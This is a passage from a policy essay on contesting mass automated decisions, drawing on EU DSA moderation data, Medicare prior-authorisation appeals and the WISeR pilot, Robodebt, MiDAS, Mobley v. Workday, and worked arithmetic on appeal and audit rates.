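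Green's objection is strongest where a law requires only that a human be involved somewhere in the process, because a decision-maker can comply by having someone click a button. It is weaker where the law sets conditions that an outsider can check, such as access to the full file, a maximum number of cases per day or a record of how often reviewers change the result. Those conditions would not guarantee good judgement, since the second Cigna doctor presumably had more than 1.2 seconds to review van Terheyden's appeal and still got it wrong.

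### Decisions that nobody can reverse

A late review gave van Terheyden his $350, but some decisions cannot be reversed. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news outlets, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told them that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, those 20 seconds were the only review that could have helped a target who was killed.

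## How many people challenge decisions, and how often do they succeed?

A wrong refusal usually stands unless someone objects. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal when PxDx refused their claims. If people don't appeal because they don't know why they were refused, giving everyone reasons should lead to more challenges. The largest test of this is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to give reasons for almost all removals and suspensions.

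### Billions of reasons

Article 17 of the Act requires the platform to give the user a statement of reasons covering what it restricted, where and for how long, and which facts it relied on. The platform must name the law or platform rule that the post broke and explain why the post broke it. It must also disclose whether software found the post or made the decision, and describe how the user can challenge the result.

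None of this requires attributions or counterfactuals. Suppose software gives a post a high score for hate speech and removes it. The platform tells the user which rule it applied and why, which is closer to justifying the removal than to explaining the score. A justification is often more useful for contesting the removal, because she can argue that the rule doesn't cover what she wrote. But she may not learn that the software reacted to an insult she was quoting to criticise it.

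Platforms also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous six months, or about 245 a second. The platforms classed 43 per cent of the decisions, about 1.6 billion, as fully automated. Simple filters as well as AI systems may have made these decisions.

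Platforms can give reasons at almost any volume, but the reasons may not be good ones. The violation that platforms report most often in the database is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which doesn't identify the rule. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) analysed 131 million statements from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency, but also that the database leaves platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclose. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), compared 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms with the platforms' own transparency reports. Many records were inconsistent, especially those from X. Both studies examined database entries, which may be less specific than the messages users receive.

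### Complaints to platforms

Users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal complaint systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). At the current rate, platforms would issue about 15 billion statements of reasons in two years, so users probably challenge about one decision in 100. This estimate is rough because the number of statements has varied.

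Platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions, and few of the affected users would have gone to court. But the Commission's figures don't separate decisions made by software from those made by people, so they don't show whether platforms reverse automated decisions more often.

Reversal rates also vary widely around the average. Kieran Maynard compiled the platforms' own filings and found that YouTube reversed 9.6 per cent of the decisions users complained about, Amazon 67.1 per cent and the clothing retailer SHEIN 93.5 per cent. A reversal can reflect new evidence rather than a mistake, so these rates don't show how error-prone each platform is. For example, a seller may get a listing back by sending a missing safety certificate, even though the removal was reasonable on the evidence SHEIN had at the time. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

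A user who loses an internal complaint can go to an independent dispute settlement body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of closed cases.

The bodies also depend on platforms for evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, reports that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content it needs to review them independently. Eder, Russo and colleagues also name information-sharing and platforms' limited participation as constraints in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Some of them work for another dispute body, so they have an interest in stronger duties on platforms, but the problem is plausible. A user who receives a clear statement of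 reasons can still fail because the reviewer can't see what she posted. According to Tech Policy Press, platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission are discussing standards for these reviews.

People who want a platform to remove something have had less success. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported illegal posts to large platforms and complained when the platforms left them up. The platforms accepted 24 per cent of these complaints in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025, according to Arimont's (2026) parliamentary question, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

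### Refusals of care in Medicare Advantage

American health insurers publish better figures on appeals. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get their approval before treating the patient.

Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. They refused 4.1 million, or 7.7 per cent, at least in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals (about 470,000), and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those (about 380,000). About 3.6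 million refusals went unchallenged.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests in 2025 and overturned 67 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. The drop from 80.7 per cent may not mean that appeals have become less successful, because the 2025 figures cover only these six insurers and leave out appeals over urgent requests. KFF also had to weight the insurers' percentages by enrolment, because insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals.

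These figures include refusals by people, simple rules and AI systems. Insurers don't have to report how many refusals involved AI, although a bill before Congress would require them to.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known claim about appeals against an AI system comes from a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool owned by a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. The tool predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

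His estate sued in November 2023. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the complaint alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed such refusals, and that those who did won about 90 per cent of the time. Many people have since repeated this success rate as the tool's "90% error rate".

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and calls it a guide to the care a patient may need. But internal documents showed that the subsidiary wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. In 2025 the judge let the breach of contract claims proceed and dismissed most of the others. No court has decided whether the two percentages are correct.

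The alleged appeal rate of 0.2 per cent looks low beside KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole, where patients and doctors appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals in 2019 and more in recent years. But even if both alleged figures were true, we could learn almost nothing from them about the other 99.8 per cent of refusals. Federal investigators found that insurers overturned about 95 per cent of appealed refusals of skilled nursing care, and 97 per cent where the UnitedHealth subsidiary had processed the request. That two-point gap is weak evidence that the algorithm was worse than the usual process, though both overturn rates suggest that many people who did not appeal could have won.

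### Medicare's WISeR programme

In January 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began testing AI-assisted reviews in Medicare's traditional, government-run programme. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), doctors in six states need prior authorisation for 13 services, including spinal injections for back pain. Six companies use AI to review the requests. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a clinician to review every refusal. A company earns a share of the money its refusals save, but nothing for refusals overturned on resubmission or appeal.

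Under this payment rule, a company keeps its payment for a wrong refusal unless somebody gets the refusal overturned or an audit catches it, so its income depends on who appeals. CMS audits decisions and can cut payments for poor accuracy. According to EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the programme, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent.

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix, which covers Washington State, refused more than it approved. In Texas, about 62 per cent of requests passed the first stage, and the total rose to 84 per cent after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had failed the first stage. This is the closest figure to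 a reversal rate for WISeR's AI-assisted process, but the physicians' review was part of the programme and took place whether or not the patient appealed.

CMS has not published a reversal rate for appeals. According to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, members of Congress asked for appeal figures and complained that the agency had released no comprehensive data.

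Some patients could hardly have begun a challenge. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies. CMS told Zyter, in Arizona, that the company had sent no decision letters, and told Virtix that some of its letters were blank or incomplete. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical review. Even a perfect explanation from an AI system would not have helped a patient who received no letter.

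When doctors did receive specific reasons, these sometimes exposed a mistake they could dispute. *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (CBS News, 2026) describes a radiologist in Oklahoma who said he had recorded four times that his patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness. A doctor in Arizona requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the mid-back. Doctors suspect that AI invented such details. The head of Humata, the company that reviews requests in Oklahoma, said he had not heard of this happening.

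WISeR may also discourage people from asking for treatment. In its first six months, spinal injections fell by 15 per cent in the six states relative to the rest of the country, and the other services by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The researchers could not tell whether patients had needed the care they did not receive. A patient whose doctor stops offering a procedure never receives a refusal, so she doesn't appear in appeal statistics.

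The table shows how little of this evidence is about AI alone.

| Decisions | Did AI make them? | Share challenged | Share of challenges that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU platforms, internal complaints, about two years | Some; figures not separated | Roughly 1% | 30% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Some; figures not separated | 11.5% | 80.7%, at least in part |
| Medicare Advantage, six large insurers, 2025 | Some; figures not separated | Not published | 67% |
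| nH Predict, as alleged | AI predicted the length of care; its role in refusals is disputed | 0.2% | About 90% |
| WISeR, 2026 | AI assisted; a clinician had to review refusals | Not published | Not published |

### Why reversal rates do not measure errors

Suppose a bank refuses 100,000 people, and 10,000 of the refusals are wrong. Five per cent of the wrongly refused people appeal, as do 1 per cent of the others, so the bank receives 500 justified appeals and 900 unjustified ones. If every appeal is decided correctly, about 36 per cent succeed, even though only 10 per cent of the refusals were wrong. The other 9,500 wrong refusals remain uncorrected.

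Suppose 20 per cent of wrongly refused people appeal when given better reasons, up from 5 per cent, and each appeal takes half an hour of a caseworker's time, which costs €20.

| | Current reasons | Better reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals by wrongly refused people | 500 | 2,000 |
| Appeals by correctly refused people | 900 | 900 |
| Total appeals | 1,400 | 2,900 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 36% | 69% |
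| Errors that remain | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Total cost of reviewing appeals | €28,000 | €58,000 |
| Cost per corrected error | €56 | €29 |

The reversal rate almost doubles, although the bank's first decisions are no worse than before. A journalist who saw only that rate might conclude the system had got worse. The bank's costs also double, but it spends about half as much on each error it corrects. It still doesn't correct the decisions of four out of five wrongly refused people.

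In general, let e be the share of refusals that are wrong, w the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and r the share of correctly refused people who appeal. If reviewers never make mistakes,

share of appeals that succeed = (e × w) / [e × w + (1 − e) × r]

The reversal rate equals e only when both groups are equally likely to appeal (w = r). If 1.4 per cent of each group had appealed in the first example, the same 1,400 appeals and 500 successes would have meant about 35,700 wrong refusals instead of 10,000.

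Appeal statistics can only set limits on the error rate. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, 11.5 per cent of refusals were appealed and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded, so successful appeals made up about 9 per cent of all refusals and unsuccessful ones about 2 per cent. If appeals always reached the right result, between 9 and 98 per cent of refusals were wrong, because the refusals that were not appealed could all have been right or all wrong. The alleged figures for nH Predict give a range of 0.18 to 99.98 per cent.

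Appeals don't always reach the right result, and the reviewer may have seen more evidence than the first decision-maker. KFF notes that an insurer may overturn a refusal because the original request lacked a document. The appeal procedure matters too. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to look more carefully. Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, and the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act have no automatic independent review. In 2025 the reversal rate was 47 per cent in Medicaid and 43 per cent in the marketplaces, compared with 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage.

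Estimating the error rate requires checking a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care* (2022). Reviewers examined 250 refusals from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13 per cent of refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, insurers overturned more than 80 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. Treating that reversal rate as the error rate would give a figure about six times the inspector general's estimate.

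### Do explanations lead people to appeal?

The benefit in the second column of the table depends on better reasons making wrongly refused people four times as likely to appeal. Research on affected people casts some doubt on this.

People often do not know that they can appeal. Gupta, Collins and colleagues (2024) surveyed insured working-age Americans for *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers in the U.S.* Fewer than half of those who reported a billing error had challenged the bill. The most common reason for not challenging it was not knowing they had the right to, particularly among younger people and those with low incomes. These people already believed the bill was wrong, so a sentence on how to challenge it might have helped them more than an explanation of how the insurer had calculated it. When an insurer refused care that a doctor had recommended,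 more than half of the patients said neither they nor the doctor had challenged the refusal.

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a decision. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 people whose posts had been removed from the discussion site Reddit. More than a third did not understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. In a related study of Reddit, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), explanations were associated with fewer removals of a user's later posts, which suggests that people used the explanations for recourse.

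For *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues asked 267 people to judge imaginary loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no effect from human oversight. Seeming fair is good when the decision is right, but an applicant who finds the bank's letter fair may not check her record for errors, such as another person's late payment.

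Suppose the bank's letters become more persuasive but no more informative. The share of wrongly refused people who appeal falls from 5 to 2 per cent, and the share of correctly refused people who appeal falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The bank receives 650 appeals, of which 31 per cent succeed. Its managers might conclude from the fewer complaints and lower reversal rate that the system had improved, although 9,800 errors would remain instead of 9,500.

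An appeal process doesn't necessarily satisfy people. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several ways of appealing a social media platform's decision. None made people feel that the decision was fairer or that they had more control, compared with having no appeal. Many people used their appeals to object to the automation itself or to the platform's inconsistency, and explaining a single removal would not resolve those objections.

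These studies measured what people thought or how they behaved later. None compared appeals by people with a good case to appeals by people without one, which a decision-maker would need. A bank could make this comparison by randomly sending refused applicants one of two versions of its letter, then checking whether a sample of refusals from each group were correct, whether or not the applicants had appealed. The better letter would lead more of the wrongly refused applicants to appeal, even if it also led to more complaints.

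### What people lose while they wait

A successful appeal can still come too late. Large Medicare Advantage insurers typically answer a standard request within about a day but can take up to 30 days to decide a standard appeal. In the survey by Gupta and colleagues, nearly six in ten people whose insurer had refused care said the refusal delayed their treatment.

WISeR has caused long waits even without formal appeals. CMS wants its contractors to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey, hospitals in Washington State said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks. Doctors there said that appeals can add further weeks (Fu, 2026, *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*). A New Jersey doctor said that one patient had already gone to hospital for more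 expensive care before a back procedure was approved. CMS says that the programme aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care, and Humata's head says that 88 per cent of requests with supporting clinical data are approved immediately. This speed is a benefit of automation, but it does not help the patients still waiting, who are the ones who need an appeal.

Losses from a suspended account can also be permanent. If a trader earns €100 a day through a platform that suspends her account by mistake, and she complains and gets it back after 30 days, she has lost €3,000. The platform would count her complaint as successful, but restoring the account only prevents further losses unless the platform also pays her the lost income.

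Better explanations could lengthen the wait if the decision-maker doesn't hire more reviewers. Suppose the bank makes its 100,000 refusals every working day and has enough staff to review 1,400 appeals a day. If better explanations raise the number of appeals to 2,900 a day, the queue grows by 1,500 a day. After four weeks, 30,000 appeals are waiting, and a new one waits more than 21 working days before anyone opens it. The bank would need to slightly more than double its review staff to stop the queue from growing, and add still more to clear the backlog.

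## What if the same error is repeated in thousands of cases?

A backlog of 30,000 appeals is easier to clear if most of them concern the same mistake, because correcting one rule can settle those together. But someone has to notice the common cause, and the decision-maker has to act on it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a tribunal rejected the same calculation in hundreds of appeals while the government kept using it.

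### How Robodebt created false debts

An Australian welfare payment depends on what the recipient earns in each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings recipients had reported with the annual totals employers had given the tax office. If the two didn't match, it asked the person to explain the difference online. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), if the person could not, the system divided their annual income equally among the year's fortnights, and the department demanded repayment of any benefit above what they would have been due on that averaged income.

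Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule, but a typical kind), the system calculates a debt of

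13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

The department routinely added a 10 per cent penalty, here A$585. She actually owes nothing.

Every figure in her record is correct, so checking her data would not expose the mistake. Averaging works for someone whose pay never changes, but many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours, as Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission that investigated it, explains in The Conversation. Students were especially likely to get a false result because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

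The department could have explained this formula without SHAP. It could have written, "Your employer reported A$26,000 for the year, which is A$1,000 a fortnight, but you reported nothing." It could also have given a true counterfactual, that she would have owed nothing if she had earned A$2,600 or less that year. Both explanations would have been faithful to the formula even though the debt was false.

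An attentive reader who objected to the division by 26 would have had to prove what she earned in each fortnight, sometimes five years earlier. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file and could ask employers for this information. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, an advocacy group's selection of passages from the official report, shows that the department planned to apply the new process to 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. The department went ahead even though a pilot suggested that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

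### Why successful appeals did not stop it

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases (about 79 per cent) in which the tribunal did not accept debts calculated by averaging, and 114 in which it did.

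Each ruling decided only one person's debt. The first level of the tribunal heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them. An appeal to the second level would have made the cases public, but the department did not appeal Carney's rulings and went on averaging other people's incomes. About 381,000 people eventually got money back, roughly 900 for every case in which the tribunal had rejected averaging.

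The New Daily (2023) reported from the Royal Commission's hearings that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per employee. Her staff had other work, but one of them could have tallied the reasons the department was losing.

Outside scrutiny also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law. The Royal Commission found that two departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office, partly by concealing critical information about legal advice from 2014. In August 2018, draft advice that the Department of Social Services had requested from a law firm also concluded that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the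 advice finalised and did not act on it.

### What did stop it

A court case was harder to ignore. In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, but the department cancelled the debt, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato then sued over a debt of A$2,754, for which the department had taken her whole tax refund. When the department obtained her actual pay records, it found she had owed A$1.48. Her case continued, and in September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. Later that month it conceded Amato's case, and the court declared the demand for payment invalid.

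Amato's victory settled the legal point but did not itself repay anyone else. Katherine Prygodicz, whom the department had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, led a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The government repaid A$746 million and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

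The Royal Commission had powers that individual claimants lacked. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and described how officials had hidden that it had no legal basis. The lawyers for the class action then appealed against the first settlement, relying, according to Law Society Journal, on new evidence about senior public servants. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct.

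The Federal Court approved a second robodebt settlement, of A$475 million, on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered, The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports, so the average is A$3,800 each. The lawyers expect to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027, about seven years after the scheme stopped.

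### Similar failures in Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but also accused people of fraud. From October 2013, its MiDAS system divided the wages employers reported for each quarter evenly across the weeks of that quarter, so someone who worked for part of it and then claimed benefits could appear to have hidden earnings. The system sent these people questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and recorded fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

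The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 85 per cent were wrong, or about 34,000 false accusations. (The often-quoted figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases.) Employees had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44 per cent were wrong. Human involvement may have prevented some errors, but the two sets of cases may also have differed in other ways.

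The agency stopped making automatic findings of fraud in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. People who had also lost homes or jobs wanted damages, but Michigan's Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022 that they could sue the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, seven years after the class action began.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal combined a harsh rule with a risk model. The tax authority reclaimed a whole year's allowance from parents over small mistakes, such as an unpaid part of a childcare bill. From 2013 it also used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, with Dutch citizenship as one of its features. The employees doing the checks could not see why the model had flagged a family. Courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019, so even parents who appealed usually lost. The government resigned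 over the affair in January 2021.

### Why one person's reasons do not reveal a pattern

Suppose a hiring system rejects 75 per cent of applicants over 40 but only 60 per cent of younger ones. It rejects an older applicant because her skills are a poor match for the job. That may be true, and it tells her nothing about either percentage. The disparity is a difference between two rates,

P(rejected | over 40) − P(rejected | under 40) = 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15

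and her letter is evidence of only one rejection in one group.

Even a long series of rejections proves little by itself. If each application has an independent 5 per cent chance of leading to an interview, about 6,000 of every million people who send 100 applications will get no interviews without any discrimination (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006).

Somebody therefore has to compare cases, and the records must contain enough information to do so. In the hiring example, an investigator needs the ages and results of all applicants, including those who succeeded. An employer that doesn't record ages makes this comparison much harder, even though it may believe it is protecting older applicants.

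An explanation of the whole system can expose a shared error without any statistics. For example, a lawyer who is told that a system divides annual income by 26 can see that this conflicts with a law that assesses each fortnight separately. But the Robodebt proposal that went to an Australian Cabinet committee in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that "there would be no change to how income is assessed", so ministers approved the measure without an accurate description of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. It also recommended systems for identifying and publishing significant tribunal decisions.

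### How an audit finds repeated errors

An auditor can estimate how common errors are by examining a random sample. Suppose a bank has refused 100,000 loans, and the auditor checks 400 of those refusals and finds 40 errors. The estimated error rate is 10 per cent. The standard formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval gives

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.10 ± 0.029

or about 7 to 13 per cent. The bank has therefore probably made between 7,000 and 13,000 errors, even if only a few hundred people have complained.

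The precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so the same 400 checks would give almost the same interval for a million refusals. At half an hour and €20 per check, the audit costs €8,000, which is eight cents per refusal for 100,000 refusals and less than one cent per refusal for a million. Halving the width of the interval would take 1,600 checks.

A far smaller sample is enough to detect a very high error rate. If 85 per cent of MiDAS's automatic findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have contained about 17 false accusations. Michigan could have discovered the problem in the system's first weeks with a few days' work.

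The auditor also needs a standard of correctness from outside the system. Robodebt's software divided by 26 accurately, so an auditor who checked only its arithmetic would have found no errors. Comparing 20 debts with real payslips would have been much more informative. The Ombudsman's investigation shows that an auditor who depends on the department for evidence can reach the wrong conclusion if officials withhold it.

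An audit does not correct the other errors it predicts. In the bank's case, the auditor can name 40 people who were wrongly refused, but the thousands of others are among the 99,600 unchecked files. If most of the 40 errors have one cause, such as counting repaid debts, the bank can correct that rule and use software to rerun it on every file. If they have 40 different causes, the bank knows how serious its problem is but still needs to review the cases individually.

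### When many employers use the same model

A shared model can spread an error beyond one decision-maker. Creel and Hellman warn that if several employers use the same model with the same settings, it can shut an applicant out of a whole field of work. Even different models may fail the same people. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text on 11 datasets. They consistently found some cases that every system got wrong, and improvements to individual systems rarely helped with those cases. Their data did not come from hiring, where recruiters may also overrule the software.

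*Mobley v. Workday* is the first broad legal test of this problem in hiring. Workday sells recruitment software, and more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and employers rejected him every time, several times within hours. He sued Workday in 2023 instead of the employers. Workday denies discrimination and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

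In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally let people over 40 bring their age discrimination claims against Workday together. Their legal theory is disparate impact, so they must show that a specific practice significantly disadvantaged older people, but need not prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers used its features differently. Lin replied that the effect of Workday's AI recommendations was a question about the whole group, and that a later phase could deal with individual damages. Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered, but Lin did not accept the size of the group as a reason to leave people uninformed.

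More than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim. In September 2026 the applicants asked for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, arguing that individual lawsuits were too expensive and complex to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). They say that Workday's tools applied the same screening logic across employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

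On 10 November Workday asked the judge to refuse the new classes and break up the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that employers make the hiring decisions, that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer switches these features on and configures them for itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged contains no ages. The expert also gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

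Workday adds that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. But these applicants joined the lawsuit because employers had rejected them, so their reports would look much the same whether or not the features discriminated. A proper comparison would need the success rates of all older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

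The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. If she breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few are likely to have the money or the data for that. A rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether an employer had switched on the feature, let alone how it scored other people.

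### People whose cases are unusual

One could object that audits and group remedies help typical victims but leave out people with unusual cases, such as the loan applicant who missed two payments while in hospital. Suppose that only ten of the bank's 100,000 refused applicants have a history like hers. A random sample of 400 has about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. If the bank corrects its rule about repaid debts, her score will not change.

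Auditors can reduce this problem by also sampling unusual records. If they choose 100 cases from the 1,000 refused applicants who least resemble the people in the model's training data, they will learn much more about that group than they would from an ordinary sample. But they have to know what makes a case unusual, and the bank's records don't mention hospital stays.

Group settlements have a similar weakness. Robodebt claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment of their losses. Individually assessed payments should begin only in mid-2028, well over a year after the fixed ones, so people with unusual losses wait longest. Anyone who missed the registration deadline gets nothing from the new settlement. The earlier decision to cancel every debt that relied on averaging had the opposite fault, since it must also have benefited some people who really had been overpaid.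 That seems reasonable, because the government had no valid proof of who they were.

The objection is a good reason to keep individual appeals, but not to rely on them alone. Suppose the bank has 10,000 wrong refusals, of which 9,000 come from counting repaid debts. Reviewing all 10,000 at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours. If the bank has the right debt figures, it can settle the 9,000 in seconds by rerunning the corrected rule on the stored records, leaving 500 hours of work on the other 1,000. The woman who was in hospital still has to tell the bank what happened, but a reviewer is much more likely to have time to read her letter.

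## What would make mass decisions easier to challenge?

Schmude and colleagues note that courts could never hear everyone who has a right to contest an automated decision, so the organisations that run the systems have to handle most challenges. Those organisations can let software settle the simple cases and keep their employees' time for people like the woman who missed two payments while in hospital. The table lists five proposals for doing this. As before, a caseworker costs €40 an hour and needs half an hour for a full review.

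| Proposal | Step of a challenge it helps | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show the recorded data and rescore after a correction | Finding a ground, gathering evidence | 1 cent per refusal, and about €3.30 for each proof an employee checks |
| Let only people refuse | Reaching someone who can change the result | €20 per refusal |
| Delay the effect until someone has heard the challenge | Getting a remedy in time | Payments during the wait to people who then lose |
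| Review uncertain or high-stakes cases more slowly | Reaching someone who can change the result | €20 per selected case |
| Reopen similar cases after a successful challenge | Getting a remedy, including for people who never complained | Seconds of computing if the records show the fault |

### Correcting the record and rescoring at once

Under the first proposal, the loan applicant's refusal letter lists what the bank has recorded about her and where she can correct it. She enters her true debt, the software reruns the model, and she passes. The bank asks for proof of the repayment and approves the loan once an employee has checked it.

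When many applicants report errors, a bank can save time by rescoring each application with the claimed correction before checking the proof. Suppose 5,000 of a day's 100,000 refused applicants report an error, and the correction would change the result for 1,000 of them. Checking every proof at five minutes each would take 417 hours, while checking only those 1,000 would take 83. The other 4,000 still have a right to accurate records, but the bank can correct those later, and they learn at once that the error did not cause the refusal.

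The bank has to rerun the version of the model that made the decision. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes recommendations for American government agencies, following a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. It calls reproducibility crucial, meaning that the same inputs must still produce the same output when someone challenges the decision. A language model that answers the same application differently on different days would not meet this requirement.

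Cigna already pays some refused claims automatically when a doctor resubmits them with a corrected code, so rescoring corrected records is practical for a large insurer. Rescoring can't help when the record is right but the rule is wrong, as in Robodebt.

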